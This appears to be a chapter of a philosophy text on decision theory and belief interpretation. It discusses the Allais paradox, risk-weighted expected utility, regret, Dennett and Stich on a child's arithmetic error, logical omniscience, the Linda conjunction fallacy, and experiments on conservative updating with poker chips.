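Allais did not think that people who choose A and D need an excuse, and if he was right, the fault lies with the expected-utility rule. Mongin shows that Allais offered his example as an argument about "the rational man", not as evidence of how people behave, and that he expected very prudent people to answer this way. Decision theorists did not come to treat the example mainly as an empirical refutation until the late 1970s.

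Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, permits the common answers. It starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each possible improvement in turn, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a half chance of an improvement gets a weight of only a quarter.

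With this function, the four gambles come out as follows:

- A guarantees utility 1, so its value is 1.
- B has a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of going on to $5 million. Its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- C has the value 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D has the value 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

She prefers A to B and D to C, without any regret and with the utilities we started from. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 1 matters more to her than raising it from 0.10 to 0.11, since 1 − 0.99² is 0.0199 and 0.11² − 0.10² is only 0.0021.

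One pair of answers is very little evidence for the new rule, because with a different r and suitable utilities the rule also fits people who choose B and C. We learn more by holding r fixed and looking at other choices. Someone with r(p) = p² and these utilities should much prefer $1 million to an even chance of $5 million, which is worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to her. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would be indifferent. If the person we described with r(p) = p² gladly takes the even chance, we were wrong about either r or her utilities.

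### Telling caution from regret

The cautious person and the person who fears regret give the same two answers, but they need not agree about other gambles. Suppose we take A and B and add a 10 per cent chance that the whole thing is called off and she gets nothing. This gives:

- E: a 0.90 chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing;
- F: a 0.801 chance of $1 million, a 0.09 chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

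Choosing F does not mean refusing a *sure* million, so the person who fears regretting such a refusal compares ordinary expected utilities, 0.90 for E and 0.981 for F, and takes F. The cautious person values E at 0.90² = 0.81 and F at 0.891² + 0.09² ≈ 0.802, so she takes E.

There is also more than one kind of regret. What hurts might not be the thought of having refused a certainty, but the knowledge that the other gamble would have paid. In the first choice these come to the same thing, because A always pays. In the second they differ. If C and D have separate draws and she sees only her own, she never finds out what she missed. But suppose one ticket out of a hundred settles both gambles:

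| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Now, if she chooses D and ticket 1 comes up, she knows that C would have made her a millionaire. If that knowledge gives the outcome a utility of −10, the expected utility of D falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and she prefers C at 0.11. She has no stable answer to the question "C or D?", and she is still maximising expected utility. The three kinds of person would choose as follows:

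| Choice | Regrets refusing a sure million | Regrets seeing the other gamble pay | Cautious, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | A |
| C or D, separate draws | D | D | D |
| C or D, one draw for both | D | C | D |
| E or F, separate draws | F | F | E |

An interpreter could still defend the first column after someone chooses E by saying that she also regrets refusing a 90 per cent chance. Enough additions of this sort will reproduce the risk-weighted rule exactly, as we saw with the finer descriptions of outcomes in the first section. So these choices test only a particular claim about what she regrets.

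Experimenters have used a similar idea. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, offered people this pair of gambles, in which one draw settles both:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent. Anyone who wants more money and looks only at the prizes and their chances will take the first, however cautious she is. Someone who dreads the outcome in the last column, where she would get nothing and see that she had missed €30, might take the second. When Graham Loomes and colleagues tested an earlier version in 1992, 42 per cent of their 90 subjects took the second.

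Risk-weighting cannot explain those choices, though some of them may be errors in reading the table. Herweg and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which such patterns became much rarer when experimenters described the gambles in words instead of lining up the outcomes in a grid. People had the same information either way, so this would be odd if they had a settled wish to avoid regret. But in Herweg and colleagues' own experiment, the two formats made no systematic difference.

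### Savage changes his mind

Savage answered Allais's choice problems over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and his answers contradicted the theory he presented at the same conference. A strict definitional reading would imply that he had no utilities for the prizes when he answered, but Savage concluded that he had made a mistake.

He explained his reasoning in a 1954 book, which gave the prizes as $500,000 and $2.5 million. He drew up a table of a hundred tickets like the one above. He reasoned that if any of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, his choice of gamble makes no difference in either situation. So he should think only about tickets 1 to 11, where both situations offer the same choice between $500,000 outright and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he kept his preference for A and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had corrected an error,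 although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct this reasoning step by step. They argue that Savage really does reason his way to consistency, partly because he starts from what he prefers if one of the first eleven tickets comes up, not from the premise that rationality requires him to be consistent. His overall preference then follows from his preference about those tickets. But that preference about the tickets was a gut reaction to the table, just as his preference for D was a gut reaction to the original wording. His reasoning does not explain why his preference about the tickets should overrule his preference for D.

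Savage's comparison has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small to him. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and he concludes that he has made an error. Dietrich and colleagues point out that a given difference feels smaller next to a large number than next to zero. That would explain both reactions, but it doesn't show which one is the error, and the man could equally conclude that he is too reluctant to spend money on radios.

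The ticket table may also have changed what Savage was choosing between. He introduced it as one way to carry out the gambles, but it adds the information that the same ticket settles C and D. In the table of the three kinds of person, someone who regrets seeing the other gamble pay chooses A, chooses D when the draws are separate, and switches to C when one ticket settles both. Savage made the same choices. I know of no remark by him about regret, and his own account of his reasoning deserves some weight, so regret probably wasn't why he switched. But an observer who saw only his choices could not tell whether he had corrected a mistake or responded sensibly to a new situation.

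### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Savage was only one person, and he had a theory to defend. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried something similar with people who had no such stake. They asked subjects to choose in problems like Allais's, then gave them an argument against their choices. Few changed their answers, as Nielsen and Rehbeck note in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). There were only 29 subjects and the prizes were imaginary, but Herweg and colleagues report that later experiments with modern methods have confirmed the result.

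Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles with prizes of up to $30. Anyone who selected a rule agreed to have a choice determined by it, possibly with real money. The subjects then chose between actual gambles, which the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. Finally, the experimenters showed them each conflict between a rule they had selected and a choice they had made. The subjects could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

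To check that people were not just agreeing with whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of independence, for example, reverses your preference between two gambles whenever both are mixed with a third. Independence was popular: 83 per cent selected it, against 14 per cent for its opposite. But 75 per cent of those who selected it went on to violate it at least once. An online version with 500 participants gave similar results. This is what people did about the conflicts:

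| Rule they had selected | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite rule, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite rule, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases people made some change but were still inconsistent, or changed both the rule and their choices.)

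Across the six rules they studied, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people changed their choices in 47 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in only 13 per cent. They take this as evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but warn against generalising too far. The evidence is much weaker for independence, where people changed their choices in only about a third of conflicts. Online, they did so just as often to fit the opposite rule, which hardly anybody would defend, so their revisions to fit independence don't tell us much about it.

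Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reach the same conclusion after reanalysing the data rule by rule. People revised their choices to fit a rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and for the rule that if you choose an option from three, you should still choose it when one of the others is removed. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the second result with 451 new participants, but found no such difference for independence. They suggest that rules about mixtures of gambles may be too complicated for people to notice when they have broken them.

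Some of the people who left the conflict unresolved may have stood by their choices. Others may not have understood the problem, or may have been tired, since people revised somewhat less towards the end of the session. The comparison with the opposite rule is also imperfect, because the people who selected it online tended to understand the instructions less well.

Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test of whether they resist tempting wrong answers. When participants' choices conflicted with the independence rule, those who scored below average changed their choices in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent, compared with 27 and 30 per cent for those who scored above average. This is awkward for Savage, because if violating independence is an error that reflection corrects, more reflective people should correct it more often. The result is only a correlation,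 but it suggests that some people who give up the rule have thought about it.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the earlier design favoured the rules. Showing silly opposite rules could make the sensible ones look better, and people looking at pictures of coloured circles might not think of reasons to break a sensible rule. They therefore left out the opposite rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and used gambles whose layout could bring out possible regrets. They also let people revise all their choices, whether or not there was a conflict.

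One of their four rules was branch independence, which is very close to the rule that the Allais answers violate. If two gambles share the same chance of the same prize, replacing that prize with another in both gambles should not change which one you prefer. At first, only 40 per cent of their 237 subjects wanted this rule to determine their choices, compared with 82 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the gap, but a rule whose popularity depends so much on how experimenters present it is a doubtful guide to what people really want.

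Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the 240 clear cases across the four rules were intentional. For branch independence too, intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes. Both definitions are strict, so many cases remained unclassified. "Intentional" may also be too strong a word for someone who merely disliked a rule and left her choices unchanged.

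When someone sees what her choices imply, changes one of them and is glad she did, an interpreter can reasonably record a mistake and keep the utilities that fit her revised choices. If she understands the argument and stands by A and D, the interpreter can call her answers a mistake only by a standard she does not accept. The interpreter also cannot tell from her refusal whether she is cautious or afraid of regret, and would have to offer her E and F to find out.

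## Wrong change at a lemonade stand: interpreting errors in reasoning

Someone who understands the argument about the Allais gambles and still picks A and D may not have made a mistake. A wrong answer to a sum is clearly a mistake, because everyone agrees on the right answer. But an interpreter still has to say what the person believed when they got the sum wrong, and most answers lead to false predictions about them.

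Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981) describes a neighbourhood boy who sells him lemonade and hands back 2 cents too little. Stich doesn't mention the price, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose views Stich was attacking, supplied one in his reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). In Dennett's version, a glass costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy returns a dime and a penny, which is 11 cents instead of 13.

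### What the boy believes

Suppose that the boy is honest, knows his coins, and sees his mistake as soon as the customer asks him to check. Several false beliefs, or a dishonest desire, would make 11 cents a sensible amount to hand over. Each of them also implies something else about him that isn't true:

| Possible explanation | What it predicts | What this boy would do |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents | He would swap a quarter for 23 pennies | Ask for 25 |
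| He thinks a glass costs 14 cents | He would ask for more from a customer who puts down 12 cents | Take the 12 cents |
| He thinks a dime and a penny make 13 cents | He would accept them as payment for a 13-cent biscuit | Ask for two more pennies |
| He thinks 25 − 12 = 11 | He would agree that 12 + 11 = 25 | Say that it's 23 |
| He wants to keep 2 cents that aren't his | The complaint would not surprise him | Look surprised and apologise |

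The fourth explanation comes closest, since he may have thought "eleven" for a second or two. But if he understands subtraction, he knows that 25 − 12 can be 11 only if 12 + 11 is 25, and he knows that it isn't. He may instead have counted up from 12 and lost his place, without ever thinking about 25 − 12.

It is safer to say that he believes he has given the right change, which explains his surprise. But he also believes that the lemonade costs 12 cents, that a quarter is worth 25 cents and that he has handed over 11 cents. Those four beliefs cannot all be true, so he could not be certain of all of them if his credences obeyed the laws of probability.

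### Whether we presume rationality first

This is awkward for Dennett because of his general theory of belief. We take what he called the intentional stance when we predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes the procedure. We work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and purposes, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett counts anything as a believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail this way. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require.

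Dennett's earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) was less accommodating of errors in reasoning. In passages that Stich quotes, Dennett wrote that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person missed some information or wanted something else. We question his rationality only later, and in extreme cases we stop talking about his beliefs and predict his behaviour from patterns in his responses, as we might predict a machine's behaviour from its design. Dennett thought that someone who professes contradictory beliefs cannot be coherently described in terms of beliefs. This view leaves little room for recording a mistake, which was one of the five responses to the forgotten umbrella.

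Stich replies that we don't do this. When the boy gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, without first wondering whether the boy undervalues quarters or is trying to cheat him. He also describes an astronaut who sends a spacecraft into a spin because he miscalculated a setting by hand, or because he forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window. We explain people's actions like this all the time, and without such explanations we could hardly decide whom to excuse and whom to blame.

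Stich distinguishes two ways Dennett might respond. Dennett could keep the ideal of perfect rationality and argue that real people are close to it. He sometimes hinted that evolution ensures this, because natural selection favours animals with true beliefs. Stich answers that it favours *useful* beliefs. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may do very well if there is plenty of other food. Dennett could instead define rational thinking as whatever natural selection favours. But then we could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what the boy ought to believe, and would have to study his ancestors' environment instead.

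The other response is to allow agents with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning, and to find out by experiment which kind a person is. Stich prefers this, and *True Believers* comes close to it. But Dennett had been uneasy about it in 1971, when he wrote that fixing a permissible amount of error in belief would be like adding a rule to chess that a legal game may contain up to *k* illegal moves.

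Speaking a language seems to me a better comparison than chess. Someone who makes a few grammatical mistakes still speaks English, and nobody has to decide in advance how many would be too many.

### Likeness to ourselves

Stich's own account explains belief attribution without an ideal. On his view, when we say that the boy believes something, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead *us* to assert it sincerely. Two such states are similar partly because they lead to similar inferences. So we find it easy to attribute beliefs to people who make the mistakes we make, but struggle when we can't imagine making their mistakes.

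He illustrates this with two employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that entailed a certain equation, and any competent engineer would have recognised the equation as a sign of danger. But nobody could have derived it at the time, because the derivation depends on a theorem proved six months after the explosion. We readily accept that Oscar believed the data and not the equation. Otto only had to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He says he saw the light, remembered the instruction and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to give the order. We would suspect a lie or a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed, so by a standard of perfect logic they are equally at fault, but Stich can explain why only Otto puzzles us.

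This makes belief depend partly on who is attributing it. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich accepts a summary of his account on which belief attributions are vague and vary with context and observer. For example, a class of seven-year-olds might find the boy's slip more natural than a bank clerk would.

### Dennett's answer

In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett agreed that the boy had made a mistake and asked which false belief it consisted in. When we point out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, because we think he believed the change was right, and to blush, because we think he doesn't want to look like a cheat. We also expect him to hit his forehead and hand over 2 cents. These predictions all treat him as rational, but the beliefs that explain his reaction do not explain how he arrived at 11 cents. Dennett argued that to explain the error, we have to stop talking about beliefs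 and desires and look at how the boy counts or what distracted him, because an error involves a step that makes no sense and that no further belief will make sensible.

Dennett concluded that there may be no fact about precisely what the boy believed when he made the error. *Interpretivism and norms* (Curry 2020) explains the general view behind this. Dennett allowed that two ways of attributing beliefs might predict a person's behaviour equally well over the long run and still disagree about an important case, and he thought no deeper fact would then make one of them right. Davidson denied that this could happen, because he thought two correct interpretations could differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, as different scales for the same temperatures.

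Dennett seems right about a passing slip, but some errors are much more regular. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed in 1978 that many children get subtractions wrong by consistently following a faulty procedure, such as taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column. A boy who does this will get 25 − 12 right, but if a customer pays for an 18-cent drink with a half-dollar, he will work out 50 − 18 as 48 and hand back 16 cents too much. He will do the same with the next customer, and he may defend his answer. An interpreter can attribute to him a definite false belief about the change that predicts what he does better than any attribution that makes him good at arithmetic.

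Dennett also attacked the idea that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place. If you pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what you will do in a high wind, your answer will depend on how much engineering you know. Dennett thought pretending to have the boy's beliefs is no different, and that to work out what you would do with them, you must ask what it would be reasonable to do.

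That is a good objection to anyone who thinks imagination needs no theory. But the theory need not be about what is reasonable. The reasonable response here is to hand back 13 cents, but we expect a small boy to get it wrong sometimes because we know that small boys do. In another paper, which Stich quotes, Dennett conceded that we learn many such generalisations from experience but insisted that they only supplement a framework of norms. Stich doubts that any such framework exists. Ought a frog to believe that there is a fly to its right, or only that there is food there? Ought Descartes to have believed his own theory of vortices? Stich doesn't think we know what these questions mean, let alone how to answer them.

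His doubts about frogs are reasonable, but they matter less for the boy, because we do know that the boy should have given 13 cents in change. We need that standard to recognise the boy's mistake, though not to predict it.

### Certainty about 181 × 457

The boy's slip is an example of the problem of logical omniscience. The laws of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth, and the usual models also assign credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic. The laws also require that if your credence is above 0.99 in each of two claims that together entail a third, your credence in the third is above 0.98, because the third can be false only if at least one of the first two is. So if the boy is more than 99 per cent confident that the lemonade costs 12 cents, and equally confident that the coin is a quarter, he must be more than 98 per cent confident that he owes 13 cents.

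*Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of an offer of £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer is "181 and 457". You want the money, you are able to say the words, and simple facts you are sure of entail that they are correct. If your credences obeyed the laws of probability, saying them would maximise expected utility, but most people will say nothing. An interpreter who insisted on both rules would have to suppose that they don't want £100 or don't believe the offer.

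Chess raises the same difficulty. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Two ideal reasoners who cared only about the result would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. The chapter also points out that such reasoners never need to calculate, because they are already certain of everything their evidence entails. Taken strictly, then, the rules can't explain why the boy counts on his fingers or why people use calculators.

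The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested that such ignorance is about words or symbols. You know that a certain number equals itself, but not that "181 × 457" and "82,717" both name it, so you can be uncertain without contradiction. But you also know how numerals and multiplication signs work, and those rules entail that the two expressions name the same number. Stalnaker therefore had to add that people keep parts of their knowledge separate and do not always combine them. He may well be right, but failing to combine them is the kind of reasoning failure that the appeal to words was meant to avoid.

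### Some of the inferences

Christopher Cherniak proposed a less demanding standard in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). To have beliefs, an agent must make some of the sound inferences that would serve its desires, but it need not make all of them, which no agent could do. It must also sometimes get rid of inconsistencies that arise.

He supported the second claim by calculating how long it takes to check beliefs for consistency. A truth table doubles in length with every independent claim, so 138 claims need 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3 followed by 41 zeros. Even a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the universe has existed. Quicker methods exist for many sets of beliefs, but people have far more than 138 beliefs.

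Minimal rationality describes the boy well. He infers from the customer's quarter that he owes some change, from the price that he owes less than a quarter, and from the complaint that he should count again. He misses one inference, but we can still easily say what he believes about everything else. The proposal does not specify which inferences an agent must make, though Cherniak added that some are easier than others and that we expect people to make the easy ones.

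Cherniak and Stich both imagined people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, doubts that this makes sense. The hard inferences involve our concepts, and we would not say someone had a concept if they couldn't follow the simplest inferences that depend on it. If a man could not see that "it is cold and wet" implies "it is cold", we would doubt that he meant *and* by "and", however well he did with complicated theorems. An interpreter therefore has a reason to expect certain inferences from everyone. The argument gives no reason to expect everyone to get 25 − 12 right, since a child can know what subtraction is and be bad at it.

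### Linda

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on an inference as simple as the one from "cold and wet" to "cold". They described Linda, a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second.

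Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second claim cannot be more probable than the first. Elliott's example of someone more confident of snow in London than of snow in England has the same structure. The students surely knew that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, so they had the concept Ludwig's argument requires, but their answers did not conform to it.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the students had judged how well each description resembled Linda, and had thereby broken a rule of probability. When they showed other students an argument from resemblance and the correct argument about inclusion, 65 per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

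### Did the students misunderstand the question?

People often convey more than their words literally mean. A student who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" might take the first to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. If so, the popular answer breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and the proportion of errors fell to 57 per cent. Katya Tentori and colleagues (2004) gave people three options about someone from Scandinavia: blond hair, blond hair with blue eyes, and blond hair without blue eyes. The third option leaves little reason to read "blond hair" as excluding blue eyes, but many people still thought blond hair with blue eyes more probable than blond hair.

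Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that the word "probable" might also mislead people, since in ordinary speech it can mean something like "believable". Tversky and Kahneman had avoided the word in one version by asking which statement people would bet on to win $10. The bet on "bank teller" wins whenever the other bet does, so nobody who wants the money has a reason to prefer the other bet, but 56 per cent chose it.

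Ludwig uses a similar defence for an older puzzle, the selection task. Four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that any card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. The correct choice is E and 4, but many people choose E and 5. Ludwig suggests that they take the rule to work in both directions, so that any card with an odd number must also have a vowel, as we would if a card shark told us that a card with a certain mark is an ace. That explains why they turn over the 5. But on that reading they would need to turn over all four cards, so it doesn't explain why they leave the 4. Ludwig attributes that to inattention, and adds that people understand the error when someone explains it.

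He also argues, as Davidson did, that we can attribute beliefs only to people who are largely rational, so no experiment of this kind could show that people are mostly irrational. This argument is a good reason to reject the claim that the participants in the Linda experiment had no beliefs, but we can't infer from it what credences they had.

### Coherent credences with noise

Perhaps the students had coherent credences and reported them badly. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts developed this idea in *Surprisingly Rational* (2014). They suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting those that fit, but misread each example with a small probability *d*. If the true proportion is *p*, the average estimate is (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*, which is closer to one half than *p* is.

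Suppose someone's memory would support a credence of 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.04 that she is a feminist bank teller. If *d* is 0.1, the average estimates are 0.14 and 0.132, close enough that random variation will often reverse their order. But with separate samples of the same size, this will happen no more than half the time, and 85 per cent of the students made the error. The model can explain that figure only if estimates for combined events are noisier, which is plausible because there is more to keep track of. If *d* rises to 0.15 for "feminist bank teller", the average estimate for it becomes 0.178, and most people will rank that description above "bank teller".

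The model makes a prediction that doesn't depend on how large *d* is, even though adding noise wherever it helps the explanation may seem too convenient. For any events A and B, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. If all four estimates are equally noisy, the noise cancels and the average should still be zero. Costello and Watts asked people about everyday events such as the weather and found averages close to zero, although the separate estimates often broke the laws of probability. That would be a strange coincidence if people had no coherent credences underneath. However, the version of the model that explains Linda has extra noise for combined events, which makes the cancellation only approximate, so this result supports the simple version better.

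Another experiment is harder for the noise account to explain. In 2013 Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo told people that someone had a degree in violin performance, and asked how likely this person was to be an expert mountaineer. They compared adding "and gives music lessons" with adding "and owns an umbrella". Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, so an umbrella-owning mountaineer is almost as probable as a mountaineer, and noise should reverse those two estimates most easily. But people made the error more often with the music lessons. The violin degree is evidence for giving music lessons but not for owning an umbrella, which suggests that people were partly judging how well the evidence supported each description rather than how probable it was.

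So noise seems to be the best explanation of many everyday estimates, and misunderstanding accounts for some of the errors about Linda. But we still need Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, or something like it, when a vivid description makes the added detail seem fitting. Students made the error for different reasons, and an interpreter cannot tell a particular student's reason from one answer.

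Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. An interpreter might therefore ask one of the students to imagine 100 women like Linda and count the bank tellers, then the feminists among them. If the student sees the problem and changes her bet, the interpreter can treat her first bet as a mistake and use the credences from her count. If she counts correctly and still bets on the feminist bank teller, no single set of credences explains both her count and her bet.

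## Bags of poker chips: people who seem to update too little

The question about Linda concerned credences at a single time, whereas conditionalisation is a rule about how credences change. In the 1960s, psychologists at the University of Michigan used bags of poker chips to test whether people follow this rule. They found that people usually changed their opinions by less than it requires. An interpreter has to decide whether these people broke the rule, or followed it but started from beliefs that the experimenters did not expect.

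### Eight red chips and four blue

Suppose one bag contains 70 red chips and 30 blue, and another contains 30 red and 70 blue. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How confident should you be that the experimenter chose the mostly red bag?

A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, so conditionalising on it multiplies your odds by 7/3. A blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, which cancels one red chip. That leaves four red chips, and (7/3)⁴ is about 29.6, so your odds should be about 30 to 1, a credence of 0.97. Only the surplus of red chips matters, so you should be equally confident after 104 red chips and 100 blue, although that sample looks almost evenly mixed.

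Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reported three experiments with problems of this kind. Most participants were conservative, meaning that they changed their probabilities by less than Bayes' theorem requires. How conservative they were did not depend on the prior probabilities or the number of chips they had seen, but they were less conservative when each chip was weaker evidence.

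*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes one such experiment. The experimenter told five male undergraduates how many of ten bags held mostly red chips, how many held mostly blue, and whether the more common colour made up 60 or 70 per cent of the chips in each bag. The experimenter then chose a bag and showed them twenty chips one at a time. After each chip, they gave a probability for each type of bag. Each student did this for 24 sequences. With the 70 per cent bags, four of the five gave answers that would have been correct if the more common colour had made up only 50 to 56 per cent. When the correct probability was above 0.999, the students gave answers between 0.80 and 0.90.

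In a further experiment, students who gave probabilities behaved as if the 70–30 bags were 55–45. Someone who treats the bags this way multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by only 55/45 for each surplus red chip, and reaches a probability of about 0.69 after eight red chips and four blue.

### Four explanations

Psychologists have suggested several reasons why someone might say 0.69 instead of 0.97. On some of them she conditionalises correctly:

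| Explanation | Does she conditionalise? | How an interpreter could check |
|---|---|---|
| She treats each chip as weaker evidence than it is | Yes, if her other credences agree | Ask how likely a red chip is from a bag she knows to be mostly red |
| She combines the chips badly | No | See whether she gives the right answer after one chip |
| She avoids extreme answers | Yes, but she misreports her credence | Let her answer in odds, or by betting |
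| She doubts that the experimenter is drawing at random | Yes | Let her draw the chips herself |

Edwards found that a simple formula fitted most of the answers. People seemed to apply Bayes' theorem after raising each likelihood ratio (here 7/3) to a power below one. He pointed out that this is the same as not believing what the experimenter said about the bags. The woman's answer of 0.69 is what conditionalisation requires if she thinks a mostly red bag yields a red chip 55 per cent of the time, but it breaks the rule if she thinks the figure is 70 per cent. In an unpublished study that Edwards mentions, H. C. A. Dale let people choose their own figures for how likely each observation was under each hypothesis. They were still conservative, so misjudging the individual observations can't be the whole explanation.

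Edwards's proposal assumed that people are worse at combining evidence than at judging single items. He wanted experts in military command systems to estimate how likely each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis, and a computer to combine their estimates. Some of his students did combine the evidence from the chips badly. In the sessions with 60–40 bags, seven of the ten students who answered in odds gave the ratio of red to blue chips so far. After eight red chips and four blue, they would give odds of 2 to 1, whatever was in the bags. Taken literally, their method makes someone certain after one red chip and undecided again if the next is blue, which conditionalisation never allows. An interpreter does better to attribute this method to them than to look for credences that would make it rational. But Edwards left these sessions out of his analysis, partly because some students said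 they were still thinking of the 70–30 bags, so the sessions are poor evidence about how people usually reason.

Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, argued that people's credences change more than their answers show. Probabilities stop at 1, so people may be reluctant to use numbers close to it. Edwards had tested this idea with fifteen students. Five divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, five stated odds aloud, and five moved a pointer along a logarithmic scale of odds. Odds have no upper limit, and both groups that used them did better, but they still behaved as if the 70–30 bags were 56–44 or 57–43. Reluctance to give extreme answers therefore seems to explain only a small part of the effect.

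Paying people for accuracy also helped in some conditions, though these results are hard to interpret. One payment scheme was linear, so someone who gave the correct bag a probability of 0.8 earned twice as much as someone who gave it 0.4. Under that scheme, anyone with a credence above 0.5 maximises her expected earnings by saying 1. Her answers may therefore become more extreme because she has noticed this, even if her credences haven't changed.

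### Doubting the experimenter

Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, argue that people might reasonably distrust the draws. They imagine a participant who treats each chip she sees as an only partly reliable report of what a random draw would have produced. In their simulation, the report is right 60 per cent of the time, whichever colour the random draw would have been. She expects to see a red chip 54 per cent of the time if the bag is 70 per cent red (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), and 46 per cent of the time if it is 30 per cent red. After eight red chips and four blue, her credence that the bag is mostly red should be about 0.66.

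This participant follows the rule perfectly. She is also more conservative about 70–30 bags than about 60–40 bags, as Phillips and Edwards found with real people, although the difference is tiny with these figures.

Participants would have been right to be suspicious. Corner and colleagues explain that experimenters could often feel a chip's colour and choose the one they wanted. In the experiment with five students, Edwards used only eight prearranged sequences, which he showed repeatedly under different conditions. However, none of the students reported noticing the repetition, and Corner and colleagues have no new data on whether participants were suspicious. They suggest letting people draw the chips themselves, because a similar change made people in another experiment pay more attention to prior probabilities. They also concede that modelling each chip as a separate report is arguably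 wrong, since all the chips come from the same experimenter.

### Cards that are hardly evidence at all

Distrust and caution about extreme answers can explain why people respond too little to evidence, but not why they respond too much. Edwards had already found that people's estimates were usually too extreme when the evidence was almost worthless. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler investigated this more systematically in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021).

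Researchers told 500 people about a green deck with more spades than diamonds and a purple deck with more diamonds than spades. The participants saw one card from a deck chosen at random and estimated the probability of each deck. Nearly all of them changed their estimates in the right direction. They typically changed them too little when the more common suit made up at least two-thirds of a deck, and too much when it made up less than 60 per cent. They treated very weak evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was. According to the formula the researchers fitted to the answers, a card that should produce a credence of 0.90 produces about 0.83, and one that should produce 0.51 produces about 0.52.

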